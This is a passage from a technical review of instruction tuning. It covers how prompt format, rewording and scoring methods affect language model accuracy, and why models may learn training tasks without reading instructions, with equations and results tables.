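When a short format is converted to a longer one, the rewriter often has to add information. CrossFit offers the least text to work from, and GPT-3.5's definitions gained 5.4 points over blank ones there, the largest gain among the four collections. Liang and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a smaller model, to do the conversion, using about 3,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 had produced. GPT-J nearly matched GPT-3.5 on average, at 36.0 against 36.3, but on CrossFit it scored 43.6, no better than a blank definition. GPT-3.5 was presumably better at working out what the task was, which goes beyond changing the format.

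Rewriting also introduces mistakes. In one published sample, GPT-3.5 had to invent a wrong answer for an entailment task. It chose a sentence in which Paul can't find his car keys and has to walk, followed it with "Paul had to walk", and gave the answer "Yes". That answer is right, according to the accompanying explanation as well, but it appears in the prompt as an example of what not to do.

To filter out bad rewrites, Liang and colleagues generated several for each task and kept the one with the lowest perplexity:

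$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the training loss divided by the number of tokens $m$ in the reference answer and then exponentiated, so it is low when a model gives that answer a high probability. Here it was computed with GPT-J on a worked example. Using it to choose among 16 rewrites raised exact match on PromptSource from 32.4 to 33.8, so errors in the rewrites lower the score, but apparently not by much. The method needs an example with a known answer, so it wouldn't work for someone who has only an instruction.

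### Converting the training data instead

A developer can't rewrite every request users will type, but can make the format of the training data consistent. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding CrossFit, FLAN or P3 to the SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS training set, either in its original format or converted to match. They removed anything that overlapped with the test tasks and tested on SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS prompts.

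Converting the format of the added data made almost no difference to average exact match, which was 38.2 with the original format, 38.8 after conversion with simple rules, and 38.7 after rewriting by GPT-3.5. Varying the number of rewritten versions of each P3 prompt gave scores between 37.4 and 39.4, with no clear trend. The lowest score came from using a single version and was below the 38.8 for unconverted P3.

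Liang and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency is less severe in this setting, which seems right. Even without conversion, the model had been trained on all of SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS in exactly the test format, and the other formats in the mixture did not stop it from learning that one. The result is weak evidence about how the model would handle a user who writes in a format that appears nowhere in training.

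They then compared format consistency with task variety on a much smaller scale. They drew 20 tasks at random from SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS and added the same 20 tasks from P3, 20 different ones, or both sets. Each score is exact match followed by ROUGE-L:

| Added from P3 | Original format | Converted format |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20 tasks | 29.3 / 46.3 | 30.8 / 47.6 |
| 20 different tasks | 28.3 / 45.3 | 30.7 / 47.7 |
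| Both sets | 29.1 / 45.8 | 31.0 / 47.8 |

Format conversion raised exact match by 1.5 to 2.4 points. The choice of tasks mattered less, as scores varied by 1.0 point in the original format and 0.3 after conversion. Liang and colleagues conclude that more variety may be worse when formats are inconsistent, based on a drop from 29.3 to 28.3. They also conclude that combining variety with consistency is the best practice, based on a lead of 0.2 points over the next-best score. Differences this small are weak evidence when they come from one random set of 20 tasks.

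The gain from conversion is better supported, since it is positive in all three rows and on both measures. It is also larger here than with the full training set. That makes sense, because the added P3 tasks now make up at least half of the training tasks, so their format has more influence on what the model learns.

### Training on less, testing on more

The FLAN experiments look at format from the other side, with models that trained on less instruction than they get at test time. Wei and colleagues broke down the scores of their three models by kind of task. They also tested the model trained on task and dataset names with those names in place of instructions:

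| Trained on | Tested on | Natural language inference | Reading comprehension | Questions without a source text | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |

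The rows tested on instructions use the same prompts, so their differences come from training. Training on names instead of instructions lowers the score by 8.6 points, and training on bare inputs lowers it by 17.9. Bare inputs change the format, but they also leave out the task. The same English sentence might need a French translation in one dataset and a sentiment label in another, and without an instruction the training data doesn't indicate which. Part of the 17.9-point drop must therefore come from ambiguous training examples.

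The two middle rows show one model, trained on names, with two kinds of prompt. On average it scores only 0.4 points higher with names than with instructions, though the gap should be clearly larger if familiarity mattered most. Even that small lead is doubtful, because the model's high score on natural language inference with names depends on CommitmentBank, a dataset with 56 test questions. It answered 83.9% of them correctly, while the instruction-trained model averaged 64.1%. That difference is about eleven questions, and without it the two models would tie on natural language inference. Across the other three kinds of task combined, the model trained on names scores 2.0 points higher with instructions, which it did not see in training, than with names.

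So a fuller instruction can make up for an unfamiliar format. Consistent with this, the model that Wang and colleagues trained on labels did better on definitions than on labels.

T0's result is less encouraging. When prompted with task definitions and two examples, it scores 32.3, only 3.8 points above the score from copying the output of a randomly chosen example in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of T0's training prompts is to blame, but we can't tell from the score alone whether they are right.

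Their experiments with smaller models make this explanation more plausible. The three-billion-parameter model that trained only on labels scored 33.7 when given definitions and two examples, about the same as T0. The version that trained on definitions and examples scored 54.3 on those prompts. Both trained on the same tasks, so poor training instructions alone can produce a loss about as large as T0's. But P3's templates are much more informative than labels, so they should have caused a smaller loss, and the smaller number of tasks probably contributed too.

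The lack of worked examples in T0's training is unlikely to be the whole cause either. The model trained on definitions alone still scored 46.4 when given a definition and two examples.

### When examples outweigh an unfamiliar instruction

In several of these experiments, a few worked examples made up for a poor or missing instruction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when this should happen. It treats a pretrained model as if it were inferring which of a finite set of known tasks a prompt comes from. An instruction is "unsupported" if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common. For example, "please revert" can mean "please reply" in Indian English, but a model may have learned "revert" almost entirely from code, where it means "undo".

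Let $t^*$ be the intended task, $t$ a competing task, $i$ the instruction, $x_q$ the new input, and $(x_n, y_n)$ the worked examples, of which there are $N$. If $\pi$ is the probability of a task before the model has seen the prompt $z$, Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the wrong task:

$$\frac{p(t \mid z)}{p(t^* \mid z)} = \frac{\pi(t)}{\pi(t^*)} \cdot \frac{p(x_q \mid t)}{p(x_q \mid t^*)} \cdot \frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t^*)} \cdot \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t^*)}$$

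The instruction contributes one factor, and each example contributes another. If the examples distinguish the two tasks, the product of the examples' factors shrinks exponentially on average as the number of examples, $N$, grows. Suppose an unusual instruction favours the wrong task by 1,000 to 1, and each example favours the right one by 2 to 1. After ten examples the two tasks are about even, and after twenty the right task leads by about 1,000 to 1.

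The difficulty is that for an unsupported instruction $p(i \mid t^*)$ is zero, so the instruction's factor is infinite or undefined, and no number of examples could outweigh it. Tong and colleagues therefore replace this factor with a finite one. A language model represents words as vectors, which makes it possible to move in a straight line from a supported instruction to the unsupported one. They use a network to score each point on the line. Since standard network components are smooth functions, the score remains finite all the way to the end, and it doesn't depend on $N$. They can then prove that, once $N$ is large enough,

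$$\left| M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x_q, t^*) \right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the probability that the actual model gives to an answer $y$, and $p(y \mid x_q, t^*)$ is the probability it should have under the intended task. The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well the examples rule out the closest competing task. The penalty for the instruction is part of $\beta$, so enough examples will outweigh it.

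This result is conditional because the finite factor comes from Tong and colleagues' choice of network. As they point out, training data can't determine what a model should do with a prompt that has zero probability in pretraining. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the gap between the real model and the idealised one. It can depend on $N$, and more examples don't necessarily reduce it. A model that never learned to make much use of examples, like the one that gained only 1.4 points from two of them, would presumably have a large $\varepsilon$.

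The result applies to an odd instruction that appears once or is repeated unchanged with every example, because copies add no new evidence. If each example comes with a different odd instruction, the penalties accumulate along with the evidence from the examples. If each instruction favours the wrong task by 3 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 2 to 1, adding examples makes the wrong task more likely. If the penalty is only 1.5 to 1, adding examples still makes the right task more likely, but more slowly. A prompt with a few scattered typos falls between the case of a single odd instruction and the case of a different one with every example.

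Tong and colleagues tested this contrast on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model, with one addition problem and up to 50 worked examples. When the examples consistently used "×" for addition, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as examples accumulated. When the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities kept fluctuating even with many examples. This result is suggestive, but it covers only one problem and measures how much the probabilities change, not how often the model is right. "×" is also a familiar symbol with another meaning, and nobody outside the developer can check whether the pretraining data ever used it for addition.

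The evidence that the choice of examples matters is firmer. In a task that matches countries with sports, the same model was 60.2% accurate when its eight examples pointed to one rule and 20.2% accurate when they fitted several. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" are similarly ambiguous, because the answer could be the capital or the largest city. Adding "Australia → Sydney" shows that it should be the largest city.

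Wei and colleagues' results fit the idea that examples make an instruction's wording matter less. They trained and tested a version of FLAN with up to 16 examples in the prompt. On CommitmentBank, the standard deviation between instruction templates fell from 14.7 to 4.4 points, while average accuracy rose from 64.1% to 82.6%. The gains were largest for tasks with long or varied answers. Wei and colleagues think this is because examples show what an answer should look like. But on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, the score fell from 74.5 to 69.2.

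When a user types a short request without examples, $N$ is zero and the product drops out of the equation. The model then has only the instruction, the input and its prior to identify the task from, and the theorem offers no guarantee.

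## How much does rewording alone cost?

Rewording an instruction usually lowers an instruction-tuned model's accuracy by a few points at most, as long as the new version has about the same length and content. An unfamiliar format can lower scores far more, by 22.6 ROUGE-L points in one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. Although the average loss from rewording is small, a few tasks lose more than 30 points. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured loss comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

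### New instructions from 36 graduate students

Gu and colleagues tested rewordings only with worked examples in the prompt. Sun, Shaib and Wallace tested them without examples in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023). They collected 319 instructions from 36 graduate students in language processing and compared them with instructions from each model's training data.

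They used three families of models. Flan-T5 is T5 trained on an enlarged version of FLAN, and T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more of P3. Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions that another language model generated.

The tests were MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection by many contributors. Like Webson and colleagues, Sun and colleagues counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. This table shows how accuracy changed when new instructions replaced familiar ones:

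| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench Lite, question answering | BIG-bench Lite, two classes | BIG-bench Lite, several classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

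The overall losses in Sun and colleagues' table average 3.8 points. In their text, they report an average loss of more than five points and a loss of 6.9 for the larger Flan-T5, which loses only 2.2 in the table. The table is more reliable because it agrees with their results for the individual datasets.

The largest drops were on individual datasets. On Vitamin C, where the model decides whether a passage supports a claim, the smaller Alpaca fell from 51.4 to 18.1 and the larger one from 54.9 to 23.6. Both Alpaca models improved slightly on the only other task with several classes. T0++ fell from 99.6 to 60.9 on WinoWhy, which is about explanations of what a pronoun refers to. That first score is odd, since no other model scored above 76.5 on that dataset.

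Leaving out Vitamin C reduces the Alpaca models' overall losses to 1.3 and 0.9 points, and leaving out WinoWhy reduces T0++'s to 0.5. This is generous to the models, because it excludes each one's worst result after the fact, and someone who needs that task still gets the large loss. But "about five points" is a poor description of Alpaca's losses, because it lost over 30 points on one dataset and little on most others.

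MMLU is the cleanest test of wording because the students wrote general instructions for its multiple-choice questions, and the familiar instructions were general too. Scores on MMLU changed by less than one point for four of the five models. For BIG-bench Lite, the students wrote instructions for each specific task while the familiar ones remained general, so the content changed along with the wording.

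Wording also matters more among new instructions than among familiar ones. For the larger Flan-T5, the average standard deviation between instructions was 2.1 points with familiar instructions and 5.2 with new ones. On a task about describing computer code, the model's mean score fell from 83.6 to 72.9 and the standard deviation rose from 1.7 to 22.2, so some of the students' instructions evidently worked well while others failed badly.

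### A wrong instruction that was in training

Sun and colleagues also gave the larger Flan-T5 instructions that were wrong for the task. They used seven BIG-bench datasets and six kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | In training? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the most similar training task | yes | 60.45 |
| From a different task with the same form of answer | yes | 57.4 |
| Right for the task, by the students | no | 56.8 |
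| Right for the task, by its designer | no | 56.4 |
| Irrelevant text | no | 39.3 |
| From the most similar training task, but negated | only before the negation | 30.0 |

A wrong instruction from training did better on average than a correct one the model had never seen, but it is safer to conclude that the two kinds did about equally well. The lead over the students' instructions is only 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about 2. The wrong instruction did better than the students' versions on four of the seven datasets and better than the designers' on three. Sun and colleagues take the higher average as a sign that such models rely too much on familiar instructions.

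Even that is surprising, but the wrong instructions still gave the model some useful information. Sun and colleagues chose them to match the form of the answer, such as picking a category. The input often makes the rest of the task fairly clear. Similarly, Gu and colleagues' model could do well with a random instruction if the examples were correct.

The wording still had some effect on the model. Negating a familiar instruction, turning it into an instruction not to do the task, halved the average score. But on language identification, it lowered accuracy by only two points, from 38.9 to 36.9.

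### Size, distance and a remedy

Sun and colleagues tested five sizes of Flan-T5, up to 11 billion parameters, and found no sign that larger models handle new wording better. When their results are averaged in the same way as the table of losses, the smallest model, with 80 million parameters, gains 1.2 points and the next loses 0.5. The model with 780 million parameters loses 6.2 points, and the two largest lose 3.1 and 2.2.

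The smallest model scored only 29.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so its score had little room to drop. Much of the peak in the middle again comes from Vitamin C, where the 780-million-parameter model fell from 72.6 to 36.4. These results don't establish a trend in either direction.

A better predictor might be a new instruction's distance from the familiar ones. Sun and colleagues measured this using the vector that the model computes near its last layer for the first token of the answer. They took the distance from each new instruction's vector to that of the nearest familiar instruction. For the larger Flan-T5, the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where the loss was 0.5 points, and 37.9 on question answering from BIG-bench Lite, where the loss was 3.4 points. The other two groups of tasks fell between these on both measures. Across individual instructions the relationship was weak,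 with a p-value of 0.08, so distance doesn't help much to predict which wording will fail.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason why distance could matter. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be a model's internal vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $y$ be the correct next token. If the vectors are close, then approximately

$$|\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

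The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability changes with the vector, and the second is the distance. If either is near zero, the two prompts must give almost the same result. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together.

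A large bound doesn't mean the actual difference is large, and the approximation may not hold at a distance of 70. Their intervention is more direct evidence. Sensitivity fell when they made the two vectors identical at a chosen layer. This is unsurprising, though, because the intervention removes much of the difference between the prompts before the later layers process them.

Sun and colleagues' remedy trains the model to respond alike to instructions with the same meaning. They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a set of extra vectors placed before the instruction. GPT-4 supplied paraphrases of about 1,000 training instructions for each model. The new loss is

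$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\left(p_r^{(j)}, p_i^{(j)}\right)$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $p_r^{(j)}$ is the model's probability distribution for token $j$ of the answer under the original instruction, and $p_i^{(j)}$ is its distribution under a paraphrase. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.8.

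This raised the smaller Flan-T5's score with new instructions on BIG-bench Lite from 51.9 to 53.7, and the smaller Alpaca's from 42.9 to 46.6. Scores with familiar instructions barely changed, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. On MMLU, the gains were 0.4 and 2.1 points.

Most of the improvement came from the KL term. Without it, a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases gained only 0.2 and 0.1 points on BIG-bench Lite. Training all the weights on the paraphrases made both models worse, and Flan-T5 lost more than nine points.

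It is less clear that the remedy works by reducing distance. The distance between new and familiar instructions fell in three of the four groups of tasks, but it rose slightly in question answering from BIG-bench Lite, where accuracy still improved.

### The same inputs with familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Sun and colleagues compared wordings within each task, so it is hard to tell from their results how rewording compares with a larger change. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) allows a rough comparison on identical inputs. It uses four datasets for relation extraction, in which the model identifies how two names in a sentence are related, for example as employee and employer.

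Ni and colleagues used two versions of the task. One asks which of several statements follows from the sentence, which is multiple-choice question answering, a task all six of their models were trained on. The other asks the model to classify the relation between the sentence and a statement, which was not among the models' training tasks. They wrote three further phrasings of each version and tested all the phrasings on 1,000 inputs per dataset.

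Each model scored lower with the unfamiliar version, by an average of 3 to 10 points across the four datasets on F1, which combines precision and recall. But models scored higher with it in 6 of the 24 individual comparisons, and T0++ gained 15 points on one dataset.

The larger Flan-T5 scored about 10 points lower on average with the unfamiliar version. The standard deviation across phrasings was at most 1.3 points for the familiar version and between 2.4 and 3.8 for the unfamiliar one. So wording had less effect than the form of the task, though its effect was larger when the form was unfamiliar.

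The two versions also differ in content. The question-answering version describes each relation in a sentence, for example that one name is "the employee of" another, while the classification version lists codes like "per:employee_of". Some of the 10 points may therefore come from the clearer answer options.

### Is the sensitivity in the models or in the scoring?

A rigid scoring program can make a change in wording appear to affect accuracy when it doesn't. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) contains an extreme case. A model had 154 of 400 answers marked correct when the prompt contained no hint, and none of 400 when it contained a misleading one. But every answer marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the scoring program did not remove. After the researchers deleted the markers, all 800 answers were marked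 correct, so the hint had changed only how often the model added the marker.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the same problem with a prompt that asks for reasoning before the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, five models averaged 79.6% with other prompts and 14.2% with this one. The scoring program read only the first character of each output, which was usually the start of a sentence. Searching the same outputs for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss, and a second repair recovered all of it.

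Some formatting failures are real, however. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, asked four models to answer in different layouts. One prompt required JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and forbade markdown. Microsoft's Phi-4 opened 85% of its outputs with a markdown code fence, and its accuracy was 0.7%. A more lenient grading program might have found correct answers inside, but the model had still broken an explicit instruction. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between the best and worst layouts was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B.

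Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models six tests, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. The first was a conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options. In the second, another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

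On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method. Its standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

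Some of the templates require a whole sentence, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, and others label the options with numbers. A method that relies on the probability of a bare label will do badly with such templates. The experiment is strong evidence against that method, but weaker evidence about the effect of plain rewording.

The objection could also apply to Sun and colleagues, who compared the probabilities of the permitted answers too. They report that exact match usually gave the same accuracy, but exact match is also rigid. Vitamin C has three possible verdicts, so Alpaca's 18.1 is worse than random guessing. This suggests the new instructions pushed it towards a wrong label, and it might have done better answering freely. Hua and colleagues found something similar in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model of the same size from the next LLaMA generation. Its standard deviation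 between templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored its answers.

Language models are imperfect judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) both raise the concern that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict. Hua and colleagues have a reasonable answer, since a second judge gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge, and three students who marked a sample by hand agreed closely with the first judge.

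According to the students' marks on 300 questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 in 73% of cases. In the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the result changed in 48% of cases. Average accuracy can hide these changes because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Any single rewording changes far fewer than 27% of the results, since a case counts as changed even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result.

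Studies that avoid the worst scoring problems still find some sensitivity, but little of it comes from wording. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, converted different answer labels to a common form before comparing them. They tested four families of models and measured how often a model gave its most common answer across variants of a question. For factual questions, these are the averages:

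| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 |
| Layout | 0.873 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 |

For questions about opinions and values, consistency under paraphrase was lower, at 0.888.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence about wording, despite its 132,000 prompts. The researchers rewrote 12,000 instructions in ten ways each and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 100. Grades varied between versions of the same instruction, but less so for instructions with a higher average grade. This is partly because the scale stops at 100, so an average near the top leaves little room for variation. Only one of the five rewriting methods was plain paraphrase. The others added irrelevant background, vague qualifications or typing errors, or changed the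 style.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests paraphrase separately from typing errors and other damage to words, though it rewords the questions and not the instructions. The researchers tried three kinds of paraphrase on six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in score. Six open-weight models lost at most 1.2 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7. Damage to words lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6 and 10 points.

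Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these drops include random variation, and recording the worst of three results exaggerates its effect. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most probable token. A drop of about one point after a paraphrase may therefore be no larger than the difference between two runs of the original prompt.

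## Why can a model learn its training tasks without learning to read instructions?

Instruction tuning rewards a model for giving the right answer, whether or not it used the instruction. If the input alone reveals the task, a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that follows it. This could explain some odd results, such as Sun and colleagues' finding that wrong instructions seen in training worked about as well as correct but new ones. It also predicts that models should be less likely to learn to follow instructions from data whose inputs reveal the task, and researchers have tested that prediction by changing the training data.

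### When ignoring the instruction costs nothing

No model can push the average training loss below the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid I, X)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ that remains when both the instruction $I$ and the input $X$ are known. For a model that ignores the instruction, the lowest possible average is $H(Y \mid X)$. The difference between them is the most that a model can gain from using the instruction:

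$$\Delta = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid I, X)$$

This difference is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the instruction. It is symmetric, so it also equals a difference in uncertainty about the instruction:

$$\Delta = H(I \mid X) - H(I \mid X, Y) \le H(I \mid X)$$

The term on the right, $H(I \mid X)$, is the uncertainty about which instruction came with a given input. If each task has one fixed instruction and each input could only belong to one task, the input determines the instruction, so $H(I \mid X)$ and $\Delta$ are both zero. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives this bound for robots that act on camera images and written commands, but nothing in it is specific to robots.

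Suppose a model is trained to give the plural of a noun and to say whether a film review is positive or negative. It can do both tasks perfectly without reading the instructions, by making single words plural and labeling everything else positive or negative. Its loss is then zero, so further training won't change this. If someone types "First letter:" followed by "cat", the model answers "cats".

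The shortcut stops working when the tasks share inputs. Suppose the second task uses the same nouns as the first but asks for the first letter. The right answer for "cat" is then "cats" half the time and "c" the other half. Without using the instruction, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per example.

| Training data | Lowest loss if the model ignores the instruction | Lowest loss if it uses the instruction |
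|---|---|---|
| Plurals of nouns, verdicts on reviews | 0 | 0 |
| Plurals and first letters of the same nouns, in equal numbers | 0.69 | 0 |
| The same, but 90% plurals | 0.33 | 0 |
| Plurals and first letters share inputs in 1% of all examples | 0.007 | 0 |

The last row matters for large collections. The shortcut fails on a few shared inputs, but the penalty is so small that training may do little to correct it.

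Even when tasks share all their inputs, the model only has to tell the instructions apart. It could separate these two by checking for the word "letter" or by comparing their lengths. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to distinguish 1,024 instructions, more than the 757 in Wang and colleagues' English training set. A model could therefore treat a whole paragraph of instructions as a label for its task, which would work perfectly on the training tasks but wouldn't help with a new one.

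Paraphrases don't change this calculation. If "cat" comes with five differently worded requests for its plural, the input no longer determines the instruction, so $H(I \mid X)$ is above zero. But the answer is always "cats", so $\Delta$ is still zero. Using the instruction lowers a model's loss only if the instruction changes the answer. P3's templates for news articles don't meet this condition, because they all share one reference answer. Paraphrases may still help in other ways, for example by making a model less dependent on one wording.

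All this concerns the lowest loss a model could reach. A zero $\Delta$ means only that the loss doesn't favour following the instruction, and training could still produce a model that uses it. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a vanishing $\Delta$ prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies.

### Direct measurements of the shortcut

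Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, described the same problem before instruction tuning existed. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples, which serve the same purpose as an instruction. In one of their cases, the model sees a picture of a rotated object and has to give the angle of rotation. It needs the examples to work out the object's normal position. But if training uses only a few objects, the model can memorise the normal position of each one and ignore the examples. It will then do well on new pictures of those objects and fail on any new object. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this problem can't be detected by testing the model on new inputs from the training tasks.

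One standard way to keep a model from ignoring its examples is to shuffle the labels between tasks. If class 1 means "dog" in one task and "cat" in the next, the model has to use the examples to work out which is which. Shuffling isn't always possible. A system that suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and history might learn to ignore the history, but its designers can't prevent that by assigning drugs to symptoms at random.

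In robotics, Lian and colleagues measured how well a model can do with no instructions at all. They trained one on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and gave it only the camera image in training and testing. These are success rates in percent:

| Group of tasks | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
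| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the top three groups, each scene belongs to one task, so the image is nearly enough to identify it. The Goal group is like the toy example. The same bowl, stove and drawer appear in several tasks, so the image doesn't show whether the bowl goes in the drawer or on the stove.

The table shows that a model could manage without instructions, but not whether a model trained with them uses them. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tests this by giving trained robot models a blank prompt. On LIBERO's Object group, one model's success rate barely fell, from 100% to 96.0%. Another fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, and a third from 89.2% to zero. So models can differ greatly in how much they rely on the instruction, even when the scene alone shows which task to do. The score of zero doesn't prove that the third model understood its instructions, because a model can depend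 on having its usual prompt without understanding what it says. A model can also contain information about the instruction that has little effect on what the robot does. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the late layers of each model with over 99% accuracy, even though behaviour often didn't depend on it.

The obvious remedy is to pair each input with several instructions that have different answers. *CAST* (2025) does this for robots, and *MUFFIN* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does it for text. *MUFFIN*'s training set has only 1,463 inputs, with about 46 instructions for each. A three-billion-parameter T5 trained on it scored 42.6 ROUGE-L on Wang and colleagues' English test tasks, compared with 41.4 for the best of eight other training sets. The lead was larger when averaged across four benchmarks (37.1 against 32.7).

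It isn't clear how much of this comes from sharing inputs, because the nine training sets differ in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Lou and colleagues added parts of their method one at a time. The largest gain, from 37.5 to 41.2, came from turning some open questions into multiple choice, which mainly gives the model practice in choosing from a list of options. All the versions they compared share inputs between tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of sharing them.

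### Training on damaged definitions

If a model doesn't need the definition of a task, removing most of the definition during training should make little difference. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tried this with a 770-million-parameter T5 and the English tasks of SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS. They reduced each definition to its list of possible answers, or removed it entirely if the task had open-ended answers, such as writing a title. One task was to choose which of two possible middles makes a short story implausible. Its definition became "Label: 1. Label: 2."

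Models trained and tested with these remnants did almost as well as those given full definitions. The result was similar for the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, where exact match on classification fell from 59.2 to 56.6 and ROUGE-L on open-ended tasks from 48.8 to 45.8. T0's score fell from 61.9 to 60.7 when Kung and Peng made the same change to its training prompts.

In a related experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example in each training prompt with one whose answer had the right form but didn't match the input. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples scored slightly higher. Wrong examples at test time did lower scores, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". So the models did use examples to work out an answer, even if they had learned to do so from wrong ones.

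Kung and Peng also compared instruction tuning with random guessing. Their guesser knows the permitted labels for each classification task and picks one at random:

| System | Exact match on classification |
|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 12.8 |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 42.6 |
| T5, one training example per task | 43 |
| T5, 200 training examples per task | 52 |

Training on one example per task raised the share of the model's answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Guessing accounts for about three quarters of the total gain in score, from 12.8 to 52, so the score mostly measures whether the model answers in the right form.

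This also helps explain T0's poor result on Wang and colleagues' test. Kung and Peng found that only 65% of T0's answers to classification tasks were permitted labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, its exact-match score rose from 34.0 to 51.3, and its overall ROUGE-L from 32.3 to 40.7. On classification, it then beat the smaller model trained on ten examples per SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS task, which scored 47.1 under the same restriction. T0 could evidently do many classification tasks but gave its answers in the wrong form.

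### Which words in a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, took definitions apart more carefully. They labelled the content of every definition by hand, with categories such as the description of the input, the action to perform, the list of labels, and what each label means. Then they deleted one kind of content from all definitions, retrained the model, and tested it on held-out tasks with the same content missing. These are ROUGE-L scores, averaged over three runs:

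| What was left of the definition | Share of the text | T5, 770 million | T5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| All but the description of the input | 67% | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| All but secondary details | 56% | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| All but the list of labels | 92% | 45.0 | 46.3 |
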